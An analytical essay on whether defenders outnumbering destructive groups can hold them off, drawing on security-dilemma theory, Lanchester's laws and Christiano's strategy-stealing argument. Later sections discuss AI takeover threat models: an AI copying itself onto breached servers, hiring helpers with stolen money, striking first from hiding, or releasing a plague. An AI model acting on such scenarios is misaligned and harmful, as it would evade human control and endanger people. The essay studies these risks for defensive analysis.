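# Offence and defence when capable actors face destructive ones

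## What the question compares

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain why states go to war more readily in some periods than in others, and writers on terrorism and computer security have since adopted it. It also applies within societies, where most people who could do great harm do not want to, but a few people do and may gain the means. The question is whether the people who build and protect can hold them off.

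The question involves three groups. The majority neither attack nor defend, and rely on others to keep their software, water and trains safe. A minority are *capable actors*, the people and organisations that have the skill and resources to build and protect, and that want society to continue. They include software companies, public health laboratories and police forces. The *destructive group* is smaller still, and its members can achieve their aim through damage alone, without capturing or holding anything.

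Many people who do harm fall outside the destructive group. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts those who attack computer systems into states, criminals, politically motivated "hacktivists", terrorists, thrill seekers and insiders. A criminal gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom wants money, so it needs victims who can still pay. A state that breaks into a rival's ministry usually wants information. Terrorists, whose motive is disruption or destruction, fit the destructive group best, though Lohn judges that they have so far had rather little technical skill. Insiders are hard to classify because they may work for the capable actors until they attack.

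Lohn also points out that the target of an attack is often defended by someone else. An organisation may buy its antivirus software from one company and its protection against floods of hostile traffic from another, while the developers of its other software repair flaws it has never heard of. The majority are likewise targets whose safety depends largely on work that capable actors do elsewhere.

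### Why war between states is a different case

Jervis (1978) gave the standard statement of the theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Jervis argued that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage, because a state can then protect itself without greatly endangering its neighbours. In his definition, offence has the advantage when "it is easier to destroy the other's army and take its territory" than to defend one's own.

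This theory concerns two parties of the same kind, either of which might attack and both of which have something to lose. Later formal work often keeps that setting. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, for example, two states choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. When defence has a large advantage, attacking is difficult, so a low level of arms is enough to deter it.

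Much of this changes when the attacker is a destructive group. The security dilemma is a tragedy of mutual fear between states that would both have settled for peace, and a group that wants damage would not have settled for it. Reassurance has no purchase on such a group. (Capable actors may still frighten one another, which is a separate problem.)

The loss of deterrence is more serious. Jervis accepted that there is no defence against nuclear weapons, but he treated the result as equivalent to an advantage for defence because retaliation would destroy the attacker. His reasoning applies only to attackers who have a homeland and a population and want to keep them. Against people who have none of these, or whom nobody can identify afterwards, the threat of such retaliation does not make up for the lack of a defence. I would not say that destructive groups cannot be deterred at all, because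 their members may care about their own lives, their families or their cause.

 

The comparison of offence and defence has already been extended beyond states. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, notes that the campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan produced a literature on insurgents and terrorists that fits the same terms. But the definitions came from conventional war, and some need revising before they apply to non-state actors.

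### Cost, surprise and expected success

Jervis split the offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack. The answer mainly affects arms races. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked. This mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

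The answers can differ even within one conflict. In 1914 the armies of Europe believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation and gain an irreversible lead. The navies prepared to defend, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made an early attack hopeless. A destructive group usually moves first, because capable actors seldom know who its members are until they act. It can therefore benefit from surprise even where each dollar spent on attack achieves very little. The closest capable actors come to striking first is arresting the group's members.

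Most later writers kept the cost question and set the timing question aside. In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so a higher ratio is better for the defender. In an example from Sean Lynn-Jones, who had offered a similar definition in 1995, a state must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that has invested $1 million in defence, so the balance is 3:1.

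This kind of ratio leaves out how much each side has. Blagden reports that scholars broadly agree the balance is distinct from power and skill, and that a large enough gap in resources can overwhelm it. If attack costs a tenth as much as defence, a group with $1 million forces its opponents to spend $10 million. If those opponents can spend $1 billion, they may still be safe, even though offence has the advantage.

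Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) raise two further difficulties in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Lynn-Jones's single number implies that if $3 million just offsets $1 million, then $6 million just offsets $2 million, but the ratio may not stay fixed as both sides spend more. The cost ratio also assumes that an attack either works or doesn't, and that the sums invested determine which. But an attack on a power grid might black out one district or a whole country, and nobody could predict which.

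Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore start from a *contest success function*, a formula that economists use to study conflict. It calculates the degree of success an attacker can expect from what each side invests. Success can be a yes or no, or a quantity such as the area of land taken. For a destructive group, it might be the number of deaths or the days without electricity. Investment can mean money, military capability, or the value to each side of what it gives up. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that the last of these often matters most for strategy but is hard to measure. It differs greatly from the money spent when an attacker expects to die, because the attacker may spend a few thousand dollars but also gives up their life, which most people would value far more.

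On Garfinkel and Dafoe's account, an offence-defence balance exists only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors, so no single balance covers every case. Evidence about European armies trying to seize provinces therefore can't be applied to anything else without a further argument.

### Conquest and destruction

The attacker's objective makes the largest difference. In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) uses "offense" to mean taking and holding territory, which excludes attacks that seize nothing. He finds that conquest in this sense is almost never easier than defence. He calls a period "offense dominant" when conquest was easier than usual, even if it was still harder than defence.

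Van Evera's finding about conquerors is reassuring, but much of the reason for it is that conquered territory is hard to hold. Jervis describes how an army that pushes deep into another country stretches its supply lines, crosses unfamiliar and often devastated land, and must leave troops behind as garrisons, while the defenders fight harder for their homes. A group that wants to poison a reservoir faces none of these problems, because it has to reach the target only once and doesn't have to stay. The finding therefore offers little reassurance about destruction, whether or not destruction is in fact easier.

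Conquest is more dangerous than damage in that its gains can add up. Van Evera stresses that when conquest is easy, a state can use the resources of one captured province to take the next. An attacker that only causes damage, such as a group that wrecks a power station, gains no money or recruits directly from it, although the attack may weaken the people who would stop the next one, and notoriety may bring the group followers.

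### Four different outcomes

Claims that "defence wins" or "offence wins" often run together four questions:

1. Does a given attack succeed?
2. Does any attack succeed in a given year?
3. Can society recover from the harm?
4. Does society survive?

A defence that is excellent against a single attack can still be likely to fail at least once in a year. Suppose that destructive actors make 100 attempts in a year and that capable actors stop each one with a probability of 99%. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defenders would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts.

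Independence is a strong assumption. If all 100 attempts relied on the same trick, they would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of any success in the year would fall to 1%, but if one attempt succeeded, all 100 would.

The risk also depends on how severe the attacks are. If one successful attack in 1,000 does harm that society cannot repair, the chance of irreparable harm in the independent version of the example is roughly 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. If the figure is one in ten, irreparable harm within the century is almost certain, even though the defenders are equally good and the number of successful attacks is the same. We can therefore conclude fairly little from a long record of attacks, successful or failed, without knowing how bad the worst of them could be.

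A society can survive irreparable harm, such as the permanent loss of a city. Jervis thought states were much harder to destroy than people, and he quoted Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, divides protection into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response stops it before it reaches a global scale, and resilience keeps humanity alive if it does. The paper is about extinction, which is more extreme than the collapse of a society, since people could outlive their institutions. But the layers explain why failure at one point need not be fatal, because stopping attackers is only the first layer.

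### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Some scholars doubt that the balance is a usable quantity, and Blagden says the theoretical debate is at an impasse. One dispute is over whether a state can show peaceful intentions by choosing defensive forces. Defensive realists, who think restraint often serves a state's security, say it sometimes can. Offensive realists, who think states always seek more relative power, reply that an aggressor would fake the signal and that forces built for defence can also be used to attack.

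Blagden reports that critics consider the cost ratio inherently unmeasurable, and that some prefer measures such as the attacker's casualties per unit of territory gained. Scholars also disagree about what belongs in the balance. Some include only technology, while others add geography, diplomacy, domestic politics and military skill, which risks producing a theory that can explain any result after the fact.

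The political scientist Keir Lieber, whose criticism Blagden sets out, disputed the old rule that mobility favours attackers and firepower favours defenders. Attackers need mobility to break through, but defenders also need it to rush troops to the gap, and both sides need firepower, whether to stop an advance or to clear the way for one.

The dispute about signals matters little here, because nobody expects a destructive group to offer reassurance. Lieber's objection still applies, since a method for finding flaws in software is useful both to those who repair them and to those who exploit them. Blagden answers that the ease of attack affects whether those who already have a motive for war decide to act, but does not create the motive. I think this is also the right way to treat destructive groups, since they are defined partly by their motive.

 

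Lohn notes that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean the likelihood of conflict, spending, the extent of damage, an aggressor's power to coerce, and even the daily nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. He doubts that a single definition covering all of these is feasible or desirable. He thinks it is more useful to ask which way a new technology shifts the balance, because the goal is to move the balance towards defence wherever it stands now.

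Knowing the direction of change may well be enough for someone deciding which protective research to fund, but not for someone who wants to know whether a society will last. If the yearly chance of ruin falls from 2% to 1%, that is an improvement, but the chance of ruin within a century is still about 63%. So the level matters too, even though estimates of it are poor. Lohn mentions his own earlier work, in which cost estimates for offensive cyber operations differed by six orders of magnitude.

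## The case that destroyers have the advantage

Many writers on security think that causing damage is easier than protecting against it. Some of their reasons apply to a single machine or building but have little bearing on a whole society, while others apply to both.

### Order and disorder

The most general reason is that a complex thing works in only a few of the arrangements its parts could take, so a random change nearly always makes it worse. Suppose a machine has ten parts, and only one of their 3,628,800 possible orders (10 × 9 × 8 and so on down to 1) works. A builder has to know which order that is, but a saboteur can stop the machine by swapping any two parts, without understanding it.

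The philosopher of biology Kim Sterelny points out in *Dawkins Vs. Gould* that the parts of an organism are so finely adjusted to one another that almost all large random changes are disastrous. Even a horn that looked useful as a weapon would leave a horse worse off unless its skull and neck had also changed to bear the weight.

This shows that breaking an object usually takes less knowledge than making one, but not that a society is easy to break, because a society can work in many different arrangements. If a bakery burns down, its customers buy bread elsewhere. A town that loses a bridge or a bank can carry on slightly differently, and its people will notice the damage and start to repair it. Even the horse heals from cuts and infections, although a random change to its design would probably have killed it.

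A saboteur can ruin one machine without understanding it, by swapping two parts, but usually needs a good understanding of a large system to bring it down with a single act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how attackers might damage a power grid by taking over digital thermostats and switching them on and off every few minutes, until the surges burned out the grid's transformers. Nobody would find this attack by making random changes. At the time of writing, the three authors thought that only states or highly skilled operatives could carry out such operations, and they feared that AI would give others the skill.

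### Many points to defend

On 12 October 1984 a bomb exploded in the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was staying for her party's conference. The Provisional IRA, which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, had hoped to kill her and her cabinet. McIntyre (2024), in *The Iron Lady and the IRA*, quotes the group's statement from later that day: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always."

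The IRA wanted a political concession and offered peace in return, so it was not a purely destructive group. But its statement is probably the best-known version of an argument that applies to any attacker. The defender must cover every point, while the attacker needs only one gap.

The earlier arithmetic for 100 attempts also applies to 100 targets. If each target has a 99% chance of holding, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one falls is again about 63%. With 500 targets, it is over 99%. These figures are for equally strong targets, so an attacker who can tell which targets are weakest will do better.

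Greater resources may not protect the defender. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson gave an example in which the defender works 10,000 times as hard as the attacker and still loses. He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. With so many bugs, testers find one about every 1,000 hours.

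In Anderson's example, Paddy works for the IRA and can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing, which is enough to find one bug. Brian, who protects the British Army's computers, has 10 million hours of testing a year. Anderson says that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in that time and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But Anderson's assumptions imply 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, so the defender is even worse off than Anderson claimed. At that rate, Brian would need about 69 years to have a 50% chance of finding any particular bug.

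Brian, the defender, loses because different testers find different bugs. Paddy, the attacker, can use any bug he finds, and Brian can stop him only by finding the same one. Anderson adds that perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, in which case Paddy needs about 100 volunteers. Together they would still do only a hundredth as much testing as Brian.

Anderson saw two ways to reduce the defender's disadvantage, both of which leave fewer points to defend. First, a single repair may remove a whole class of bugs. For example, if half of the dangerous bugs come from the same kind of memory error, a new compiler (the tool that turns programmers' code into machine instructions) might eliminate that half. Second, designers can make the security-critical part of a system small enough to check completely. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make programs harder to write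 and software companies wanted to attract developers.

Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. Hendrycks and colleagues note that operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave flaws unrepaired for years or decades. The system may have to run without interruption, the company that wrote the software may have closed, or other equipment may work only with the old version. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be more resilient.

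An attacker must also complete many steps undetected, so the contest is less one-sided than the IRA's statement implies. The argument still holds for the narrower claim that some attack will eventually succeed.

### When one failure is not enough

According to McIntyre, the IRA believed that if it had been lucky enough to kill Thatcher with the bomb, Britain would have withdrawn from Northern Ireland. The explosion killed five people and injured 34 others, but Thatcher escaped. The conference reopened at 9:30 that morning, less than seven hours later. The leader of the opposition expressed his solidarity, public support for Thatcher rose, and left-wing Labour politicians broke off their talks with the IRA's political wing. The police later caught the bomber, as the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* recounts.

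This is limited evidence about recovery, and nobody knows what would have followed if Thatcher had died. But an office that someone else can fill is a form of redundancy, and Britain had a new prime minister within a month after a gunman killed Spencer Perceval in 1812.

The Black Death was a far more severe test. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it killed roughly half the population of Europe. European society survived, although its population took generations to recover. But most medieval Europeans lived close to where their food grew, and a modern city that lost its electricity and transport might cope much less well, even with a smaller shock.

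The risk of disaster depends on how many targets must fall to cause one. Suppose there are 100 targets, each holds with a probability of 0.99, and they fail independently. The defenders will lose at least one target 63% of the time. But if society has enough spare capacity to do without any nine of them, disaster requires ten to fall, and the probability of that is about 1 in 13 million.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the targets fail independently. Suppose the attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a flaw shared by all 100 targets, which would bring them down together. Suppose also that each target is slightly more secure in other respects, so that its overall chance of holding is still 0.99. The table compares the two cases.

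| Number of targets that must fall | Chance if failures are independent | Chance with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 63% | 60% |
| 2 or more | 26% | 23% |
| 3 or more | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| 5 or more | 0.34% | 0.32% |
| 10 or more | about 1 in 13 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

The shared flaw makes the disaster about 13,000 times more likely while slightly reducing the chance of smaller failures. An analyst who studied years of ordinary failures would struggle to tell the two cases apart. So a good record against small attacks is weak evidence of safety against a large one, unless someone has also looked for causes that could make many targets fail together.

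Such causes are common. Targets may run the same software, depend on the same power supply or trust the same employee. Anderson's example is one such case, since the bug that Paddy finds is in every copy of the program. Backups help much less when they share the weakness of what they are meant to replace.

Layers of defence help much less when they share a weakness. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), a post on the LessWrong forum, recommends safety engineering's Swiss cheese model, in which several imperfect defences cover one another's holes. If three layers each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, an attack gets through all three one time in 1,000. If the layers always fail together because the same trick defeats them all, an attack gets through one time in ten.

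otto.barten and Martin also state what they call the single domain theorem. It concerns AI systems that try to take over the world, and it holds that if attackers can win in a single domain, and victory there is enough for a takeover, then the whole defence fails. This is true almost by definition. Everything depends on whether such a domain exists, and the authors admit that they are unsure how strong an AI system would have to be in any one of them. They suggest that the ability to make an extremely deadly bioweapon might be enough.

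### Slow to build, quick to break

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argues in *The Great Asymmetry* that people and nature can build nearly every complex system only step by step, but that destroying one can take a tiny fraction of the time. He extends a remark Lagrange made after revolutionaries guillotined his friend, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, in 1794. Lagrange said that it had taken only an instant to cut off Lavoisier's head and that France might not produce another like it in a century. Gould's other examples include the loss of the library of Alexandria, the fire that destroyed much of London, and the loss of the last moa, a flightless bird of New Zealand that had taken millions of years to evolve.

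Gould thought that people perform 10,000 small acts of kindness for every rare moment of cruelty, and he did not conclude that destroyers win. He thought the asymmetry explains why the rare moments matter so much, and that science had made them more destructive. He guessed that 20 Hitlers ruled over small groups of Europeans a thousand years ago, but that having only bows and battering rams limited the harm they could do.

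His examples differ in how much could be recovered. Replacing something can take much less time than creating it. London took centuries to build, but people did not need centuries to rebuild it after the fire, because they still had the site, the skills and trade with the rest of the world. Lavoisier's published chemistry outlived him, but the moa is gone for good because none survived elsewhere.

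A single blow could make the moa extinct only because people had already killed every other moa. No single hunter could have exterminated the species while thousands of birds could still breed. The last step in a long process of destruction is often quick, but comparing that step with the whole history of construction would be misleading.

A society can keep working even if things take much longer to repair than to break. Suppose that a power grid has 1,000 transformers, that it can run without any 50 of them, and that each takes two years to replace. If attackers destroy ten a year, about 20 will be out of action at any time, and the grid will keep running. It makes no difference whether each attack takes a second or a week. To black out the grid, the attackers would have to destroy more than 25 transformers every year for some time, or more than 50 at once.

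The thermostat attack would be dangerous because surges could burn out many transformers before anyone had replaced the first. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that replacing one can take years. The attack could also lengthen that time by cutting power to the factories that make transformers.

Irreversible losses, unlike repairable ones, accumulate, so a steady rate of loss eventually uses up any spares. If nobody could ever replace a transformer, losing ten a year would exhaust the grid's spare capacity in five years. Gould's asymmetry therefore threatens species, and humanity itself, much more than buildings and machines. For most of what a society uses every day, it is more useful to compare the rate of damage with the repair time and the spare capacity.

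### Weapons that multiply

Some weapons can copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a special danger of biological agents, because a small release can grow into a worldwide catastrophe before anyone has a treatment. The same argument applies to anything else that copies itself.

If a harmful agent starts as a single copy and doubles in number every day, there are about a million copies after 20 days and about a billion after 30, so a ten-day delay makes the problem roughly 1,000 times larger. Suppose defenders can destroy 1,000 copies a day. If they start after nine days, they face 512 copies and can remove them all that day. If they start two days later, they face 2,048 copies, which double faster than the defenders can clear them, so the defenders will never catch up without more capacity.

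Ordinary redundancy does little to protect against a self-copying agent, because extra targets of the same kind give it more to infect. One breach can spread to places the attacker never reached, so even a small, local attack can become a shared cause of failure.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, takes seriously the possibility of "grey goo", microscopic machines that would copy themselves and cause destruction on a huge scale. He argues that something like this often-ridiculed scenario has happened at least twice, first when life began and again when organisms filled the atmosphere with oxygen. These events show that self-copying things can transform a planet. They are much weaker evidence that a small group could build one, or that it would spread too fast for people to respond, because both happened long before humans existed.

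Exponential growth also eventually stops. The agent runs out of hosts or materials, people isolate what is still safe, and some defences can spread by copying too. Repair and spare capacity perhaps weaken this argument for the destroyers less than any other, but it applies only to weapons that multiply.

### Laws and side effects

Capable actors have to obey the law and answer for the harm they cause, while destructive groups do neither. otto.barten and Martin apply this point to a future contest between AI systems that try to seize power and AI systems under human control that defend people. An attacking system could copy itself onto any server it broke into and hire helpers with stolen money, but a defending system's owner would be liable for what the system did.

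Several kinds of organisation might run the defence, and each faces limits. A private security company may have few legal options outside its clients' own systems. Police can act only after somebody has broken a law, and only on their own territory. An army or a secret service can operate abroad, but doing so may start a war. These limits don't depend on AI, and human defenders already face much the same ones.

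Side effects slow protectors down even where the law allows them to act. Vaccines that spread from person to person might one day help stop a new disease, but otto.barten and Martin list their legality and acceptance among the open questions. Someone who wants to release a pathogen doesn't have to settle these questions. Waterworks operators may also put off a repair because their customers need water, but an attacker has no reason to mind if the supply stops.

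But the law also helps protectors a good deal. They can raise money openly, employ large staffs, speak to the public with some credibility and call on the authorities for help, as otto.barten and Martin acknowledge. A group in hiding can do little of this. Legal limits on protectors probably matter most in the first hours of a fast attack, when waiting for permission is harmful, and much less in a contest that lasts for years. Governments can also relax the rules in an emergency, although looser rules may endanger the people they are meant to protect.

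Anderson points out that some protectors benefit from weak defences. He imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans. Keeping it secret would allow the agency to spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese, and the agency would get the credit for any success. Capable actors who keep such a flaw secret leave open a gap they know how to close, and a destructive group may find it too.

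He compares the situation to piracy, which European powers once used as an instrument of policy. In his account, attack at sea was too easy until the great powers agreed to deny pirates safe haven. Pirates then lost the places they relied on, although merchant ships still could not be safe everywhere. The comparison is encouraging in that it shows protectors who cooperate can sometimes change the conditions that make attack easy, though they may take a long time to decide to do so.

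### Power in anyone's hands

Most of these arguments concern how easy it is to cause harm, but the case for the destroyers is most worrying where technology increases how much harm one person or a small group could cause.

Anders Behring Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway, but he did not endanger humanity. Nielsen uses the case to ask how much more damage one such person could do as technology advances. He thinks a deeper understanding of the world gives ordinary people more power both to improve it and to damage it, and that nobody can reliably have the first without the second. In his view, the danger of a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, depends mostly on how much power it gives to whoever directs it, or to itself. Some people worry mainly that such a system would escape human control. Nielsen thinks this focus is mistaken,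 because even a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage on behalf of a doomsday cult.

Hendrycks and colleagues share the concern about cults. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group with limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues believe a similar group with AI assistance could do far worse. They conclude that AI is "often offense dominant" and would restrict access to the most dangerous systems, but their argument covers only biology and critical infrastructure.

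One historical example cited for this view is the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American programme to intercept nuclear missiles. It never produced an impenetrable shield despite heavy investment. Defence is especially demanding when each failure is terrible, since a shield that stopped 99% of 1,000 missiles would still let ten through. But the missiles belonged to a superpower, so the case is not evidence that a small group could overwhelm a much richer defender.

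Nielsen's greatest fear is what he calls a recipe for ruin, a simple and cheap procedure that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He says nobody knows of one today. He also stresses that whether a procedure would qualify depends on circumstances as well as the laws of nature. A germ that devastates one population may hardly affect another that is already immune, and long-range missiles would have been less dangerous if an effective shield had come first. For most possible recipes, success would therefore depend partly on what capable actors had already done.

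Some recipes for destruction may be "dominant", meaning that they would defeat almost any defence. Nielsen's extreme example is an easy way to make a large black hole on the surface of the Earth, which he considers logically possible but implausible. Redundancy and repair would be useless against it, because it would destroy both the targets and the people who could repair them. The only protection would be to stop anyone from developing the technology.

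He expects that people will eventually discover recipes for ruin if science continues under its present institutions, though he does not argue for this in detail. He admits that people's views on this depend on their training, and suspects that economists worry less than physicists because they have less sense of what the physical world may contain. His main reason for expecting surprises is the atomic bomb. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure that it would never go off. Leahy's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident claims that no such surprises remain. But it is weak evidence of what a small group could do, because building the bomb cost 0.4% of American GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

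## The case that superior numbers and resources win

People who want society to continue vastly outnumber those who want to wreck it, and they own nearly everything, so they may win even if a single act of destruction is easy. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument about AI in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He favoured opening the technology up as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He described a contest of "my good AI against your bad AI", in which smarter and better-behaved systems would take down a harmful one, much as police and armies deal with violent people.

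In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says he thinks powerful AI will arrive gradually, through the work of many different groups. He therefore expects some of them to make safe, controllable systems, which people can use against any that go rogue.

The TIME interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force and would lose it if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans have very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun said that guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

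LeCun's police example supports only a modest conclusion. American police can overpower any individual gunman, but they don't prevent every shooting. The country survives those failures because one person with a gun can kill only so many people. Superior force would be much less reassuring against a weapon that could kill millions before anyone responded. LeCun also assumes that the good systems will be smarter, which depends on capable actors having a head start as well as greater numbers.

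### What numbers are worth in a fight

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two laws for how much an advantage in numbers is worth in battle, one for each of two kinds of fighting.

Lanchester's linear law describes a series of duels, as when swordsmen meet in a narrow pass and only one from each side can fight at a time. If the fighters are equally good, both sides lose people at the same rate. When ten meet three, each side loses three, and the larger side has seven left.

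The square law describes a battle in which everyone can shoot at any opponent, so each side loses people at a rate proportional to the number of its opponents. If A and B are the numbers on the two sides and r is the rate at which one shooter disables opponents, then dA/dt = −rB and dB/dt = −rA, so A² − B² stays constant. When ten meet three, the difference is 100 − 9 = 91, so the larger side still has √91, or about 9.5, when the smaller side is gone. It loses about half a unit, whereas it would lose three under the linear law.

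Better fighters can make up for smaller numbers, but the square law makes this very hard. Quality here is the rate at which one fighter disables opponents. A side's strength is its quality multiplied by its number of fighters under the linear law, or by the square of that number under the square law. To match ten opponents, a lone fighter therefore needs ten times their quality under the linear law and 100 times under the square law.

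The advantage disappears if the larger side can't bring its numbers together. Suppose ten defenders each guard a different building, and three equally good attackers go from one building to the next. Under the square law, each fight reduces the square of the attackers' number by one, from 9 to 8 and so on. The three could destroy eight defenders and fight the ninth to mutual destruction. Under the linear law, dispersal makes no difference, and the attackers would be gone after three fights.

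| | Linear law | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors when ten meet three | 7 | about 9.5 |
| Quality one fighter needs to match ten | 10 times | 100 times |
| Isolated defenders that three attackers can match, one after another | 3 | 9 |

Both of Lanchester's laws assume that the two sides fight each other. A destructive group has little reason to do so, because it can poison an unguarded reservoir without meeting the army. The laws are a good guide to what happens once capable actors have found and surrounded the group. Before then, the outcome depends on how many sites they can guard and how quickly they can identify the group's members.

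### Copying the rival

A second argument for the larger side applies even without a battle. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined that "unaligned" AI systems, whose aims differ from those of the people they are supposed to serve, control 1% of the world's resources. People control the other 99% and have AI systems that do serve them. If these people divided into 99 groups, each group would have as many resources as the unaligned systems and could use equally good strategies for making money or winning allies. All 100 parties should then do equally well on average, so people should keep about 99% of the influence over the future.

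This is called the *strategy-stealing* argument, after a related argument in game theory which shows that the second player in certain symmetrical games cannot have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it. The claim here is only that a group of the same size as its rival has some plan available that works as well as the rival's. The group doesn't have to watch the rival and copy its moves, which would often be too late.

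Christiano relied on a result that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, each player chooses an action, and the actions determine how the players divide a fixed total. The division may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows. Taylor showed that if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k of the total, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. With k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the total.

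A game with 300 players illustrates the proof. Three players form the rival coalition, and the other 297 divide into 99 teams of three. Each team chooses its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the rival but independently of everyone else. The rival is then in the same position as each of the 99 teams, so all 100 groups can expect the same share, which is only 1%.

Taylor noticed that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the large one can spy on it. Her result still holds, because members of each team have to coordinate only with one another. The majority doesn't need to keep a common secret or be better organised than its rival.

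The argument as a whole has five premises:

1. The rules treat everyone alike, so that two groups with equal resources and the same plan do equally well.
2. There is a fixed total to divide, and one side's loss is the other's gain.
3. The majority knows the rival's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its actions.
4. A plan that works in the rival's circumstances can also work in someone else's.
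5. Influence is flexible, so people can gain it now and decide later what to do with it.

Taylor herself was unsure about the fourth. The best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has, so the majority would have to copy the rival's method of turning its circumstances into a plan. She did not know how to extract that method from another agent's behaviour.

The result also concerns an average. A coalition with a 99% chance of keeping everything and a 1% chance of losing it all has an expected share of 99%. Someone dividing up an inheritance might accept that gamble, but a society that took it every year would probably lose everything within a century.

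### When a majority gets more or less than its share

A majority can sometimes do much better than copying would allow. Taylor describes a game in which each player picks a number, and those who picked the most popular number split the whole prize. If there are 100 numbers, a coalition with 51% of the players can secretly pick one at random, and each outsider has a 1% chance of guessing it. The coalition can then expect at least 99% of the prize. A small coalition therefore has no strategy that guarantees it a worthwhile share in every game of this kind.

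But a comment below Taylor's proof points out that in other games a majority can lose money even when the rules treat everyone alike. Suppose five people have $1 each and choose either red or blue. Those who choose the more popular colour lose their dollar, and those who choose the less popular colour share that money. If two allies choose different colours, the other three end up with at most $2.50 between them, although they started with $3.

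Two of the three can copy the allies by choosing different colours, but the third then has to join one side, which makes that side lose. This doesn't contradict Taylor's theorem, which guarantees a coalition of 60% only half the total. The shortfall is small for a very large majority, since the theorem guarantees a coalition of 98.5% about 98.48%. The shortfall is therefore not a serious problem for capable actors, though the premises are a more serious one.

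### Why copying doesn't stop a destroyer

The premise of a fixed total fails when someone wants to reduce that total. Copying a rival's actions works for actors who want more of what the rival is taking. But if a destructive group burns down a forest, capable actors who want to preserve forests would gain nothing by burning down another, even though they could do it just as easily.

Suppose a society has 100 units of wealth, and a group with one unit discovers how to destroy 50 by spending it. The holders of the other 99 units could buy a great deal of the same destruction, but they need protection or repair, and the symmetry result doesn't tell us what either would cost. So the argument cannot show that defence is affordable. That depends on the offence-defence balance for that kind of attack, which strategy-stealing seemed to let us ignore.

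Christiano accepted that people who want a barren universe have an advantage of this kind. He added that if 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, the 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. The majority can't make the same threat, because it wants to keep the world. Christiano was unsure how serious this problem is, but he could imagine it being a big deal. A group that wants destruction for its own sake is worse in one respect, because no concession would persuade it to stop.

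War, famine and disease would also hurt people more than some of their possible opponents. An AI system indifferent to human life could release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that provide food, and people could not respond in kind because the system would not need to eat or breathe. Christiano noted that machines might instead be the more vulnerable side, because they depend on a great deal of complex infrastructure. The difference in vulnerability matters much less when the attackers are human and want to survive, because they need food and air too.

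### The hidden first strike

The copying argument describes a contest that lasts long enough for both sides to gather resources. Critics of Christiano pointed out that a rival with 1% of the world's resources could instead wait in hiding and then eliminate everyone else in one blow. The majority could eliminate the rival first, but only if it knew the rival existed. One critic thought that even 0.25% would give such a group a high chance of victory with current technology, but offered no calculation, so the figure is best taken as an expression of alarm.

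Although capable actors can't copy a rival's strike, they can copy the search that led to it. If a rival's AI system could find a fatal weakness in the water supply, 99 comparable systems could look for the same weakness and report it to the waterworks. Christiano made a similar point when he said that people would use the rival's procedure for finding strategies rather than wait to observe the strategy itself.

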